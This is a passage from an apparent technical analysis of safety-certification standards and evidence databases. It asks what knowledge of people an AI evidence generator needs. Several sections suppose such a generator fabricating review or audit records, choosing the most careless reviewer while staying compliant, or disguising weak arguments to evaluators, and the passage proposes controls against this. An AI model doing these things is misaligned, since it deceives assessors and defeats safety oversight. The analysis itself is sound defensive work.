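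Comparing names would show that B is not A, and comparing managers would show that D is in a different position from B. Distinguishing E from F takes other facts about the organization, its budgets and release authority, which an ordinary organization chart may not show. DO-178C would have accepted any of the four for verification, because it requires only someone other than the developer.

The second edition of ISO 26262 remains in force, although ISO has marked Part 2 for revision. Work on its replacement began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The draft of Part 8 that went to ballot in October 2026 still covers the interfaces between customers and suppliers, according to ISO's scope statement. That ballot lasts 12 weeks, into January 2027. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the third edition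 would not appear until 2027. Publication early that year looks unlikely, as the committee may still have to deal with comments after the ballot.

### Predictions about drivers, operators and attackers

Neither standard requires a company to predict what its own engineers believe or want. However, both require predictions about people outside the development team.

Under ISO 26262, engineers set the ASIL from the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others involved could avoid the harm (controllability). If the brakes respond too weakly, the rating depends partly on whether drivers will press harder or steer away in time. The company has to validate its assumptions about how people respond.

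This calls for a model of how people behave, but the model can be narrow. Engineers could measure drivers' reaction times and pedal forces in a study and use the results without modelling what the drivers think.

Deliberate actions are harder to handle this way. The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in the hazard analysis, and the 2010 edition also requires companies to consider malevolent and unauthorized actions. On the machine with the blade interlock, an operator in a hurry may tape down the cover switch, and a generator that had information only about switches and blades would probably miss this. A list of past incidents would help, but anticipating a new form of misuse requires some idea of what the operator wants.

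The 2025 draft of the third edition adds that a safety strategy must consider human influence on functional safety, although the committee limited the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis. A company could have people write that analysis and give a confined generator only the resulting safety requirements and criticality levels. The generator would receive the requirement that the interlock detect a taped-down switch, without having to infer why anyone would tape it down.

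### Whether documents can show competence and culture

A manager who judges someone competent to review ASIL D code is partly predicting that they will find serious faults. Certificates and past projects support that prediction, but a reviewer who has them may still work carelessly or not recognize a gap in their own knowledge. The 61508 Association warns that people who take on work outside their experience often do not realize what they do not know. Curtis counts knowing one's limits, and speaking up when a task exceeds them, as part of competence.

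Personal qualities matter even more for assessors. The *Competency framework for independent safety assessors* from the IET, a British engineering institution, includes "behavioural competence", meaning the conduct and character an assessor needs, such as the ability to remain independent. ZVEI notes that there is no established qualification scheme for road-vehicle safety assessors, so the industry relies on their experience and reputation. Reputation is harder to record than experience because it depends on what other people think of the assessor's judgement.

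A company can still turn much of this into evidence. It could give B code containing known faults and record how many B finds. A manager could then write that B is competent to review ASIL D code, giving the date and the reasons. A generator would only have to retrieve the manager's prediction. If the company asked the generator to choose the reviewer or write the manager's reasons, the generator would have to estimate how well B was likely to perform. Even then, it would only be predicting B's skill at finding faults, and it would need to know much more about B to manipulate B.

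Safety culture is harder to document. ISO 26262 requires the company to create and maintain a culture that supports functional safety, but the work products for that part of the standard are the company's rules and processes, evidence of competence management and quality management, and any reports of safety anomalies, with no separate evidence of culture. Annex B gives examples of good and poor safety culture, but it is informative, and Part 2 states that readers must not treat informative material as a requirement. An auditor therefore cannot fail a company merely because it lacks one of the signs of good culture.

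The table paraphrases the main signs and adds what documents could reveal about each.

| Subject | Sign of a poor culture | Sign of a good culture | What documents could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Nobody can trace who made a safety decision | The process makes every such decision traceable | Nearly all of it: the decision, the person and the date |
| Priorities | Cost and schedule always come before safety | Safety has the highest priority | Whether the company delayed a release because of an open safety problem |
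| Rewards | The company rewards people for saving time and money at the expense of safety | Rewards encourage safety, and dangerous shortcuts bring penalties | Bonus rules and payments, but not informal favors |
| Checking | Developers put undue pressure on the people who check their work | The process provides enough independence | Reporting lines and authority, but not private pressure |
| Disagreement | Colleagues shun people who object, or managers mark them down | The company seeks different views and encourages people to report problems | Objections and the objectors' later appraisals, but not objections that nobody dared to raise |
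| Learning | The company has no systematic way to improve | Improvement is part of every process | Changes to the process after earlier faults |

An assessor can more easily find evidence of a poor culture in documents than proof of a good one. If three engineers objected to a release and all three then received bad appraisals, the assessor would have good reason to worry. If nobody objected, the anomaly log would be empty whether the product was sound or the engineers were afraid to speak.

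An auditor can learn more by interviewing staff privately or watching a review meeting. The interview notes would then also be a record that a generator could cite, but their reliability would depend on someone's judgement of whether the engineers were speaking freely.

A company with thorough paperwork might therefore satisfy an assessor on culture even though its engineers kept quiet about faults. The company would then comply with the requirement without achieving its purpose. Giving the generator a behavioural model of the engineers would not solve this, because an assessor would still need evidence that the predictions about them were right.

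The table below sorts the main requirements by the most demanding information each one needs about people or organizations. A requirement that needs a person's place in the organization chart usually also needs their name or staff number.

| What it needs | Requirement | Standard | What a generator could work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name | Identify the people responsible for each activity | Both | A staff table linked to the plan |
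| A name | Inform people of their responsibilities | IEC 61508 | Dated messages or signed acknowledgements |
| A name | Appoint a safety manager | ISO 26262 | The appointment record |
| A name | Use a different person for the check (I0 and I1) | ISO 26262 | The identities of author and checker |
| A place in the organization chart | Divide work between customer and supplier | ISO 26262 | The signed agreement |
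| A place in the organization chart | Use an assessor from an independent department or organization | IEC 61508 | Departments, management and resources |
| A place in the organization chart | Use a checker with a different direct superior (I2) | ISO 26262 | Reporting lines |
| A place in the organization chart | Use a checker with separate management, resources and release authority (I3) | ISO 26262 | Reporting lines, budgets and release rights |
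| A judgement about conduct | Ensure that people are competent | Both | Training and test results, plus a manager's recorded decision |
| A judgement about conduct | Evaluate a supplier's ability to comply | ISO 26262 | Past results, plus the customer's recorded decision |
| A judgement about conduct | Audit whether people follow the processes | Both | The auditor's findings |
| A judgement about conduct | Maintain a safety culture | ISO 26262 | Rules, anomaly reports and interview notes, which may still be misleading |

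## What the organizational requirements contribute to the safety argument

A company can meet requirements about reviewers, managers and auditors without knowing how they make software safer. DO-178C lists what an applicant must achieve, but mostly leaves out the reasoning that would connect an independent review to a safe aircraft. A generator with no information about the organization is missing part of the engineering problem if the organization helps make the software safe. If the organization only makes the evidence more believable, something else might be able to do that instead.

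Holloway and Graydon tried to recover the missing reasoning, under an agreement that NASA and the FAA signed in 2012. They wrote it as an assurance case, as if the committee that wrote DO-178C had argued for every objective.

### How the study rebuilt the argument

Holloway and Graydon followed three rules so that they would describe the standard they had and not the one they would have liked:

- **Faithfulness to the text:** They used the wording of DO-178C wherever possible and consulted DO-248C, its explanatory companion, when the wording was ambiguous. To their surprise, this removed nearly all the activities from the argument, because an applicant may replace those.
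- **Minimum speculation:** Where neither document gave a reason for an objective, they did not invent one.
- **Explication before evaluation:** They finished the whole argument before judging whether it was any good.

Each piece of the argument has a conclusion, premises that support it, and a warrant, which explains why those premises are enough. The evidence at the bottom of the argument consists of DO-178C's data items. The study also separates the main argument about the software from a confidence argument about whether the evidence is trustworthy. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and York had proposed this separation in 2011. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C's objectives divide "rather cleanly" between the two arguments, with a few exceptions.

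An earlier attempt by the MITRE Corporation followed the chapter structure of DO-178B, so its top conclusion was only that the developers had taken the standard into account. That structure could not show what each chapter contributed to safety.

The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticized early drafts of the NASA version, and audiences at two conferences raised no strong doubts about its accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that the study matches the text, but weaker evidence of what the committee intended, since nobody had a full statement of the committee's reasoning to compare the study with.

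### The software in one argument, the organization in another

At Level D, the least critical level with any objectives, the main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This conclusion has two main premises.

The first claim is that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, meaning that they add detail without losing or distorting anything. To support this claim, the applicant shows that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, and are accurate and consistent.

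The other premise is that the compiled program is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements. To support this premise, the applicant shows that the program complies with those requirements, handles abnormal conditions and is compatible with the target computer. The applicant also shows that any partitions between parts of the software work, and that the parameter data files are correct and complete.

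None of these supporting premises refers to people. The warrant is that correct software is safe. This is false in general, because a program can correctly implement a dangerous requirement. Holloway and Graydon accept this warrant for aircraft because a separate safety process determines what the system requirements must contain and which level the software needs.

One organizational duty does belong in the main argument. Software developers must tell the safety assessors about derived requirements, which come from the developers' own design decisions and not from a higher-level requirement. Suppose the braking software had to meet DO-178C, and engineer A decided that it should reuse the last valid pedal reading during the switch to sensor 2. A would need to tell the safety assessors, because an old reading could be dangerous. A dated message would be enough to record that A had done so.

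Everything else about the organization belongs to the confidence argument. Its conclusion is that the evidence justifies as much confidence in the software's correctness as Level D requires. It has five premises.

| Premise | What it adds at Level D | What it involves about people |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The applicant defined the work in advance, including special matters such as approval of tools | Roles |
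| Verification of verification | The checking itself was sufficient | Nothing |
| Configuration management | The evidence belongs to the version that will fly, and problems do not get lost | Who may change or release an item |
| Quality assurance | People followed the plans, and the final product matches its records | Independence and authority |
| Certification liaison | The authority agreed to the method and received the evidence | Contact between applicant and authority |

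The case for configuration management is the easiest to follow, because even a perfect test result proves little about a piece of software if the test may have been run on a different version.

The confidence argument includes technical as well as organizational requirements. From Level C upwards, DO-178C adds objectives for low-level requirements and source code. Holloway and Graydon first put the low-level requirements in the main argument, then moved them to the confidence argument, and several DO-178C experts agreed with the move. On this view, checking the intermediate steps gives the assessor more reason to believe the final result. Another analyst could have divided the objectives between the two arguments differently.

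The independence requirements are easier to place in the safety argument. At Level B, the main argument gains six technical objectives, three about compatibility with the target computer and three about whether the requirements, design and code can be verified. The extra independence supports the confidence argument. The objectives for Level A, which covers the most critical software, differ from those for Level B only in matters of confidence, so the main argument reuses the Level B conclusion. The applicant makes the same technical claims but has to give stronger reasons for believing them.

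Holloway and Graydon also reconstructed the argument for DO-330, the companion standard for software tools. At the least demanding of its five levels, the only premises left in the confidence argument are the organizational ones: configuration management, quality assurance and liaison.

The organization therefore supports trust in the evidence but is not part of the claim about the software. In the file on SR-12, the requirement to switch pedal sensors within 20 milliseconds, the measured switching time describes the software, while the fact that B is not A affects how much an assessor should trust B's review. A generator could therefore build the argument that the software is correct from technical knowledge alone, but it would need an organizational record for much of the confidence argument.

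Neither argument contains a premise about what any engineer believes or wants. The word "confidence" does not add such a premise, because the conclusion is that the evidence justifies confidence, not that a particular assessor will feel it.

### Missing reasons and trust in the records

The study could not recover the reasons for many of the objectives. In those places the warrant is little more than a claim that meeting the listed objectives is sufficient. Holloway and Graydon attribute this partly to the committee, whose members agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but often disagreed about why. They disagreed even more about which objectives belonged at which level.

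This makes the organizational requirements hard to replace. An applicant who proposes an alternative has to show that it serves the same purpose, but the standard often does not state that purpose. For the same reason, a generator trained on the text could produce what an objective requires but would have no basis for judging a substitute.

Holloway and Graydon suspect that the missing reasons also help explain why applicants report differences between assessors. If so, a generator that could predict a particular assessor's views would have an advantage, although the applicant could get much of that information by asking.

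The other main concern in the study is the integrity of the data items, since every branch of the argument ends in one. Under DO-178C, each item should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. The study had to assume that the items have these characteristics, because the objectives require applicants to demonstrate only some of them, and only for some items. For example, no objective directly requires an applicant to show that the requirements are complete.

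Truthfulness is not among the six. A generator could invent B's review of version 1.4 in a record that was clear, consistent and linked to the right requirement. An audit might expose the invention, but a generator could also invent the evidence of the audit, which is another data item. At some point, someone has to check a record against something other than another record, for example by questioning B.

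### The Overarching Properties

The study also concluded that an approval method based on arguments, with no fixed list of objectives, looked feasible. The FAA was already pursuing one. A group that first met at an FAA workshop in December 2015 reduced the goals of approval to three Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them:

- **Intent:** The written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
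- **Correctness:** The product does what the record requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** Any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact on safety.

In November 2017 the third was still called acceptability, according to Patmos Engineering's *Overarching Properties*. Innocuity is the current name.

Holloway uses a thought experiment about an oracle that always answers truthfully to explain why the properties leave out the organization. If the oracle confirmed that a landing system had all three properties, an authority could approve the system without knowing how its developers built it or whether they were competent. This fits the finding about DO-178C, since an oracle would make the whole confidence argument unnecessary.

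No such oracle exists, so Holloway expects authorities to need insight into the development process until there are substantial breakthroughs in engineering. The group therefore constrained how an applicant may demonstrate the properties. The applicant must define a process and follow it, set criteria for judging the artifacts, and keep every artifact used as evidence under configuration management.

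The constraints do not mention independent reviewers or a quality department. An applicant could propose alternatives to these but would still have to show that people had followed the defined process. Competence is not a separate requirement either. The group assumes that stakeholders know enough to say what they want, because aviation has long inferred competence from successful compliance with the rules.

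Authorities also need a way to decide whether a product has the properties. Daw and Holloway recount in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the group spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for this, until case studies exposed deficiencies in that approach. The group turned to written arguments instead. As Holloway describes it, the argument would be the basis for approval and a primary means of communication between applicant and authority.

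Under this approach, a generator would have fewer fixed organizational requirements to satisfy, but it would have to write a new argument for each product and get a human evaluator to accept it. Holloway concedes that the standard ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training and experience. A behavioural model of the evaluator would therefore be more useful here than under DO-178C, both for explaining a sound argument and for disguising a weak one.

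The properties are not yet an established route to approval. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FAA and NASA are still considering them as a foundation for approving software that existing standards cannot cover, such as machine learning. The properties are intended as an additional option, with DO-178C still available. Holloway suggests that a company trying the properties for the first time could use DO-178C as its defined process, which would bring back all the organizational requirements.

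Trials have had mixed results. Daw and Holloway list more than a dozen case studies, including one of a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery. Its developers could establish innocuity but not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data represented real conditions well enough. Paul and colleagues worked on a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. They expect an applicant's plan to be about as detailed as a DO-178C certification plan, and give the degree of independence for each objective as an example.

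### How far proof can replace people

Mathematical proof is the strongest candidate for replacing human checking. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use three families of formal methods as verification evidence. Theorem proving derives a property of the software by logical steps. Model checking explores every state that a model of the software can reach. Abstract interpretation can rule out certain errors by calculating a simplified description that covers everything a program could do.

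Researchers at York and the British company QinetiQ had studied how to argue that a proof could be at least as convincing as the tests it replaced. They submitted their results to the group that wrote DO-333. Brown, Delseny and colleagues say the group aimed to make formal methods a recognized approach to certification.

In the braking example, test T-40 originally missed a signal just beyond the valid limit. A proof that the function rejects every out-of-range signal would have covered that value. If a small, trusted program checks each step of the proof, it matters much less whether engineer A, engineer B or a generator wrote it, because the check is the same. For that one property, the assessor would have little reason to ask for an independent reviewer of the code.

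The rest of the confidence argument is still needed alongside a proof. Someone has to record which version of the code the proof covers, control later changes and deal with the authority. In *DO-333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied all three families to a two-channel flight guidance system to address the verification objectives, and did not present the work as a complete certification. When Holloway and Graydon rebuilt part of the Level D argument using DO-333, they kept the same premises and the same data item as evidence, but changed the explanation of why that evidence supported the premises.

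A proof also depends on its specification. If safe braking requires the software to switch to sensor 2 within 10 milliseconds, software proven to meet the 20-millisecond limit in SR-12 can still be unsafe. *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification* (Bender, Maibaum and colleagues, 2011) makes this its main objection to the computer scientist Zhong Shao's proposal to certify software by proof, separately from its environment. The paper adds that the mathematical model may omit something important about the hardware or the operators.

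Their example is the shutdown system of the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada. Engineers verified all of its code, tens of thousands of lines, against formal requirements, but their case to the regulators included much more than that. Bender and colleagues also argued that proof could not handle complete systems of any reasonable size, though they noted that the limit was moving. The objection about wrong specifications would apply even without that limit.

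### Human purposes return through intent

Under DO-178C, the software team receives system requirements and shows that it has implemented them. Other processes address whether those are the right requirements. The Overarching Properties make that question part of the demonstration, because one of them, intent, requires comparing a written record with what people want. Holloway calls what people want a "collective intellectual understanding", which exists in the minds of stakeholders until someone writes it down.

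A method that removes most of the organization from the argument therefore needs knowledge of people for a different reason. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) similarly redefines correctness as the degree of confidence that software is fit for its purpose. It warns that automated tools work only with "digital shadows of reality". A proof tool for the brakes, for example, would have the text of SR-12 but no access to the driver whose car has to stop.

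A generator would not need a full behavioural model of the people involved. It would need to represent what drivers, safety engineers and regulators want from the brakes, but could ignore what they think of each other or how they respond to pressure. Much of this knowledge can come from documents. Paul and colleagues want customers, safety engineers, AI engineers and regulators, among others, to specify and agree on the conditions in which a system will operate, and a generator could work from the signed agreement.

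The difficulty is making sure the requirements are complete. For example, nobody may have written down that drivers expect the pedal to feel the same after the switch to sensor 2. To notice the omission, a generator would have to predict that expectation, or at least know enough about drivers to ask. A company could have people complete the requirements before giving them to the generator, but then people would be supplying the evidence for intent.

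### The case for keeping process requirements

Bender and colleagues classify evidence by its distance from the product and compare it to evidence in a trial. The software and its specification are like the defendant. Test results and proofs are direct evidence, like material evidence, while development processes and staff qualifications are indirect, like circumstantial evidence. They think current standards put too much weight on indirect evidence, partly because engineers lack good direct measures of dependability. They would still keep indirect evidence because it can add confidence.

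Defenders of process requirements can also argue that direct evidence may be wrong or selective. Suppose A runs T-40 fifty times, the software misses the limit twice, and A files the report of a run that passed. Every statement in the report is true, but the file is misleading, and rereading the report will not reveal the two failures. A separate tester has less reason to hide them, and a quality engineer with authority can demand the results of all fifty runs.

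When European and American regulators tried to reduce DO-178C to its essentials, they kept independence, the requirement that separate people do certain checks. A joint task force examined what each activity in that standard and its counterpart for electronic hardware achieves, and why. The result, EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023), contains 20 criteria, all about what a development process ensures. The criteria explicitly require independence for verification and for process assurance, which checks that people follow the process. The task force also expects independence for other checks at Levels A and B.

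The task force distinguishes measures that directly affect whether a product behaves safely from those that add confidence, much as Holloway and Graydon do. Their agreement gives some support to both analyses, though they started from the same standard. In *Abstraction Layer Report #3* (2024), EASA and the FAA expect standards bodies and industry groups to apply the criteria to whole standards, such as ISO 26262. The criteria would reveal a gap in a standard that lacks independent verification. They do not cover machine learning.

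Even work based on the Overarching Properties relies on separation. Paul and colleagues want one team to develop a neural network with one set of data and another team to judge it with a different set, with neither team's work exposed to the other's data. Developers who could see the test data might produce a network that performed well only on those examples. The same reasoning supports keeping A from choosing which run to report, but here the rule separates data as well as work.

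Critics of process requirements have a good point about some of this evidence. If an assessor can rerun T-40 on version 1.4 or recheck a proof, it matters little who produced the original result. A test system that automatically saved every run would also stop A from hiding the failures, provided A could not alter the log. The applicant could then rely less on who ran the tests.

Rerunning tests and proofs does not catch mistakes in choosing what to examine. Repeating every test in the file will not reveal a test that nobody thought to write, and rechecking a proof will not reveal that A chose the wrong property to prove. Separate people might notice these mistakes, because they may read the requirement differently. We would need evidence from practice to know how often they do, because it does not follow from the argument behind DO-178C.

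## How certification databases represent people

Anyone who builds a database for certification evidence has to decide which facts about people to store, so these databases are a practical test of how little knowledge of people is enough. One, built for a US military research program, stores little more about a person than an email address and whom that person acts for. A data model of IEC 61508 adds roles and competence. To check the stricter kinds of independence, both would need additional facts about departments, which would fit in a small table.

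### RACK and the program behind it

Certification is the most expensive part of developing safety-critical software, according to *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022). DARPA, the US military's research agency, hoped to reduce the cost with its Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) program. The goal was to automate the evaluation of evidence so that certifiers could quickly decide whether a system's risk is acceptable, according to *ARCOS* (2022), a summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

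ARCOS has three phases: generating evidence, curating it, and building assurance cases from it. The Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) handles curation. GE and the software company Galois built it to collect evidence from requirements tools, code repositories and build systems in one knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two things, such as "Test T-40 verifies SR-12." An ontology, a formal list of the permitted kinds of things and links, determines what the graph can hold.

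kquick (2021), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, posted a listing of RACK's classes in April 2021. They fall into three main groups:

- **Entities** are things that a project makes or uses, such as plans, reports and source files.
- **Activities** are pieces of work, such as compiling a program or running an analysis.
- **Agents** carry out activities or bear responsibility for entities. An agent can be a person, an organization or a tool.

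RACK takes this division and the names of many of its links from *PROV-O*, a general vocabulary developed by the web standards organization W3C for recording where information came from.

In the braking example, version 1.4 of the sensor function would be an entity. One link would attribute it to engineer A, and another would mark it as a revision of version 1.3. An analysis of the function would be an activity linked to whoever performed it. A document can also have a link to its approval authority.

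RACK's person class contains only an email address, a link to a file that defines the entry, and a link called "actedOnBehalfOf" to another agent. The organization and tool classes have the same two links but no email address, so RACK describes an engineer in almost the same way as a compiler. The person class has no field for a person's department, training, authority or thoughts.

The word "belief" does appear elsewhere in the listing, but it refers to a number. Someone assessing a piece of data can record belief, disbelief and uncertainty as three values that add up to 1. These values measure how far the evidence supports a claim, but they can't predict what an engineer will do.

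The listing also shows how much data each class held at the time. Two sample data sets, one of them for a turnstile counter, contained seven tools each but no people or organizations. Small samples like these may not be typical, but they fit the way some ARCOS teams worked. Shankar and colleagues generated their evidence with automated tools, including test generators and model checkers, and fed it into RACK. They argue that no evaluator would have the resources to find all the flaws in an assurance case that fully covered management, regulation and maintenance as well as the design. That is a good reason to keep the argument about the software simple, but DO-178C still requires showing who checked the evidence.

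RACK can store that information but does not seem to require it. The listing marks some properties, such as a file's name, with a 1, which appears to mean that each file must have exactly one name. The approval authority has no such mark, so a company could apparently add a document to the database without naming an approver. The approver can also be any kind of agent, including a tool. The ontology would therefore allow a company to enter a generator as the approval authority for its own safety plan, although the company would still have to satisfy the standard.

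RACK has developed since then. GE's *RACK* (2021), an early introduction to the software, calls it "research-grade" and not intended for production use. A later GE introduction, also titled *RACK* (copyright 2021–2024), omits both points and presents RACK as working with any vendor's tools. Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal* offers it to anyone who creates an account. Neither newer description lists the properties RACK stores for a person, so the current version may store more about people than the 2021 version did.

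### Competence in a model of IEC 61508

In *Characterizing the Chain of Evidence for Software Safety Cases* (2010), Panesar-Walawege, Sabetzadeh and colleagues turned the first edition of IEC 61508 into a diagram of the information a supplier needs to collect, rather than building a general store for evidence. They drew the diagram in UML, a standard notation for software models, and divided it into ten packages covering subjects such as hazards, requirements and process.

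People appear mainly in the process package. An agent is a person or an organization, has a role such as supplier or operator, and can be responsible for particular artifacts. Each activity requires certain competences, and each agent has certain competences. One competence can include others, so someone qualified to lead a safety review might automatically count as qualified to review code.

With these links, a program can check whether a company gave a job to a suitable person. For every activity, the set of required competences must lie within the set that the agent possesses:

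required(activity) ⊆ possessed(agent)

Suppose reviewing the sensor function requires competence in the C programming language and in brake systems. If B's entry lists C but not brake systems, the check fails. The program compares labels and does not estimate how well B would do the review.

*Using Model-Driven Engineering to Support the Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (Panesar-Walawege, 2012) defines competence as the ability to perform a task successfully, which is a stricter standard than the check applies. Under this definition, the entry "brake systems" beside B's name records somebody's prediction that B can do such work.

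The 2010 paper does not discuss independence. Panesar-Walawege's thesis includes the functional safety assessment among the activities it models, but its glossary of main concepts has no entry for independence or for a department. The gap is surprising because the first edition of IEC 61508 set minimum levels of independence for assessors but offered mostly guidance on competence.

The researchers' tests would probably not have exposed the gap. They attended certification meetings for a maritime safety monitoring system and randomly selected 30 of the issues that the certification body raised. They judged that information collected under the model could have prevented or helped resolve 17 of them. Their seven categories of issue included missing traceability links and flawed arguments, but none concerned who had done or checked the work. In a later workshop at a large supplier, 11 of 12 participants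 rated the model average or better for ease of understanding, but the questionnaire had no question about whether anything was missing.

Three of the 30 issues arose because the supplier had not met the certifier's expectations, for example about which notation to use. Panesar-Walawege and colleagues propose that the supplier and certifier adapt the model to their project and treat it as a contract. The supplier would then know from the start what evidence the certifier expected. A confined generator could work from such a contract, as it could from an authority's written answers.

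A follow-up paper, *A Model-Driven Engineering Approach to Support the Verification of Compliance* (Panesar-Walawege, Sabetzadeh and Briand, 2011), added rules that a program can check. One rule requires every activity to have a named agent and an output. When the researchers applied the rules to an undersea oil and gas control system, the tool reported step by step what was still missing, including agents and their competence. This is stricter than RACK, which apparently allows a document with no approver. But the tool can only detect missing entries, so any name would satisfy the agent requirement.

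| | RACK, 2021 listing | Model of IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| How it describes a person | Email address and whom the person acts for | Role and competence |
| Responsibility for an item | Links to its author and its approval authority | Link from agent to artifact |
| Competence | No field in the person class | Compares what a job requires with what the agent possesses |
| Independence | No field in the person class | Not among the main concepts |

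The researchers expected users to add their own rules to the model. As an example, they wrote one that makes a particular kind of testing mandatory at SIL 4. A company could also add a rule about independent reviewers if it recorded where people work.

### Three independence rules for seven people

Suppose a company has two departments of three people each, and hires one outside assessor. The table identifies them only by labels.

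| Person | Department | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3 | D1 | Company |
| P4, P5, P6 | D2 | Company |
| P7 | D3 | Assessor's firm |

P1 has written an item, and someone else has to review it. In a graph, each fact is a link: a person *wrote* or *reviewed* an item, a person *works in* a department, and a department is *part of* an organization. Let *a* be the author and *r* the reviewer. The three rules are then:

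| Rule | Links to follow | Condition | Qualified reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different person | *a* wrote the item, *r* reviewed the item | *a* ≠ *r* | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Different department | *a* works in *d*, *r* works in *e* | *d* ≠ *e* | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| Different organization | *d* is part of *m*, *e* is part of *n* | *m* ≠ *n* | 7 − 6 = 1 |

Each count is the total number of people minus the number in the author's own group. That group is P1 alone under the first rule, D1 under the second and the whole company under the third.

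If P2 reviews the item, the assignment passes the first rule because P1 and P2 are different people, but it fails the second because both work in D1. P4 would pass the second rule but fail the third, which only P7 passes.

Anyone who passes a stricter rule also passes the weaker ones, because each person works in only one department and each department belongs to only one organization. Two people in different organizations must therefore work in different departments, and people in different departments can't be the same person.

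The rules need more care when the data are less tidy:

- **No reviewer:** If a company words the first rule as "no reviewer may be the author", an item that nobody reviewed will pass. The query must first find a reviewer and only then compare the two people.
- **Two departments:** If P1 works half-time in D1 and half-time in D2, the query can match D1 to P1 as author and D2 to P1 as reviewer. P1 would then pass the second rule while reviewing P1's own work. The rule should require that author and reviewer have no department in common.
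- **Missing entries:** If nobody has filled in P7's department, a typical query will leave P7 out, and only three people will qualify under the second rule.

RACK's 2021 classes could hold most of these facts, but the "actedOnBehalfOf" link is a poor substitute for "works in". The W3C definition, as reproduced by ADAPT Centre, describes one agent's accountability to another in an actual activity. An assessor the company hires might act on its behalf during the assessment without working in it. A query that treated this link as employment would place P7 inside the company and return nobody as qualified under the third rule.

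Another vocabulary from W3C, the Organization Ontology, fits better. It separates an organization, its units, the posts in each unit and the people who hold them. One of its examples is a senior post in the communications unit of the UK's Cabinet Office, with the post's holder listed only as "person161". Because posts are separate from people, a company could also attach the right to block a release to the post of quality manager, and the record would stay correct when someone new took the job.

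The example needs only 12 links: seven from people to departments, three from departments to organizations, one for the author and one for the reviewer. The grades of independence in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also depend on factors such as managers, budgets and release rights, so a real table would need more columns, but the extra checks would still compare recorded facts.

A program can therefore check independence, as the standards define it, without predicting anyone's behavior. The labels P1 to P7 are enough for this check, and the company can separately store the list that connects them to people.

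Intertek says the purpose of increasing independence is to protect better against self-confirmation bias, the tendency to find one's own work convincing. A company can apply the requirement without measuring anyone's bias, as with DO-178C's rule about who writes the tests.

### What the table cannot show

An entry can pass the check even if the review never took place. Suppose an entry records that P4 reviewed version 1.4 on 3 March, when P4 was on leave. It passes because the person, version and date are valid and P4 works in a different department from P1. GE's later introduction to RACK describes checks on data types and cardinalities (the number of values a property may have). Those checks would catch text in a number field, or a second name for a file that should have only one, but not a false entry in the correct format.

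RACK can also store a file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later changes the review record, its hash will no longer match the stored one. A matching hash does not show that the record was true when it was stored.

The table also does not show whether the reviewer was free from pressure, and it records the reviewer's competence only as a label. P4 is in a separate department, which makes pressure from P1's manager less likely, but the two managers may have agreed informally that the review should not delay the release.

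The rules also leave room for choice. Under the first rule, a generator that assigns reviewers could pick any of six people. If it could predict which of them was most careless, it could choose that person for every item and still comply. The company could prevent this by drawing the reviewer at random from those who qualify. A behavioral model would then not help the generator make the assignment.

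Fabrication is harder to prevent because it requires only an organizational record, not a model of anyone's psychology. Keeping psychology out of the generator would therefore not stop it. A generator can find the name to put in a false record with the same query that an assessor uses to check independence. If the item needs a reviewer from another department, the generator can look up P4 and write that P4 approved it.

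Someone other than the generator therefore has to supply the entries that record reviews. A company could let the generator read the staff table but allow only a reviewer's own login to create a "reviewed" link. The generator could prepare the checklist, find qualified people and report that a review was missing, but it could not record that one had happened. This restriction would not stop P4 from logging in and approving the function without reading it.

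## Whether process evidence matches what organizations do

Nobody knows how often reviewers approve code that they have barely read. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies' records with the work they describe, but Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that companies do not publish their internal data. Outsiders usually learn about the work only when something fails and investigators report on it. The other evidence is indirect, mainly defect counts, surveys and audits.

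### Defects in certified software

Airliner software has a good safety record. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. But the record alone cannot show how much DO-178B, the edition then in force, contributed to it. In the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of US experts called evidence that certification schemes work "hard to come by".

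One way to look for an effect is to compare software certified at different levels. Andy German, an engineer at QinetiQ, reported such a comparison in the US defense software journal CrossTalk (2003). Analysts had used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to count the anomalies that remained in military avionics software after testing. The systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code and included flight control, engine control and anti-skid brakes. The analysts found no significant difference between Level A and Level B software.

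Level A required more thorough tests than Level B, and the National Research Council's committee concluded that the extra testing did little to reveal serious defects. But Level A also required independent people to do more of the checking. If that caught many faults that authors had missed, Level A code should have contained fewer anomalies than Level B code.

This is weak evidence against independence. German does not give the number of systems or the anomaly rate at each level, and the Level A software may have been harder to write. Both levels also required extensive processes, so the comparison cannot show what would happen without them.

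Another of German's results supports independent review. Independent analysts found about 60 percent of all the anomalies by reading the code. The certification reviews had missed these anomalies, so a careful review by outsiders could still find many in software whose records were already complete.

Programming language made a much more visible difference to the anomaly rate than certification level did. Code in C averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, compared with 4 for SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language.

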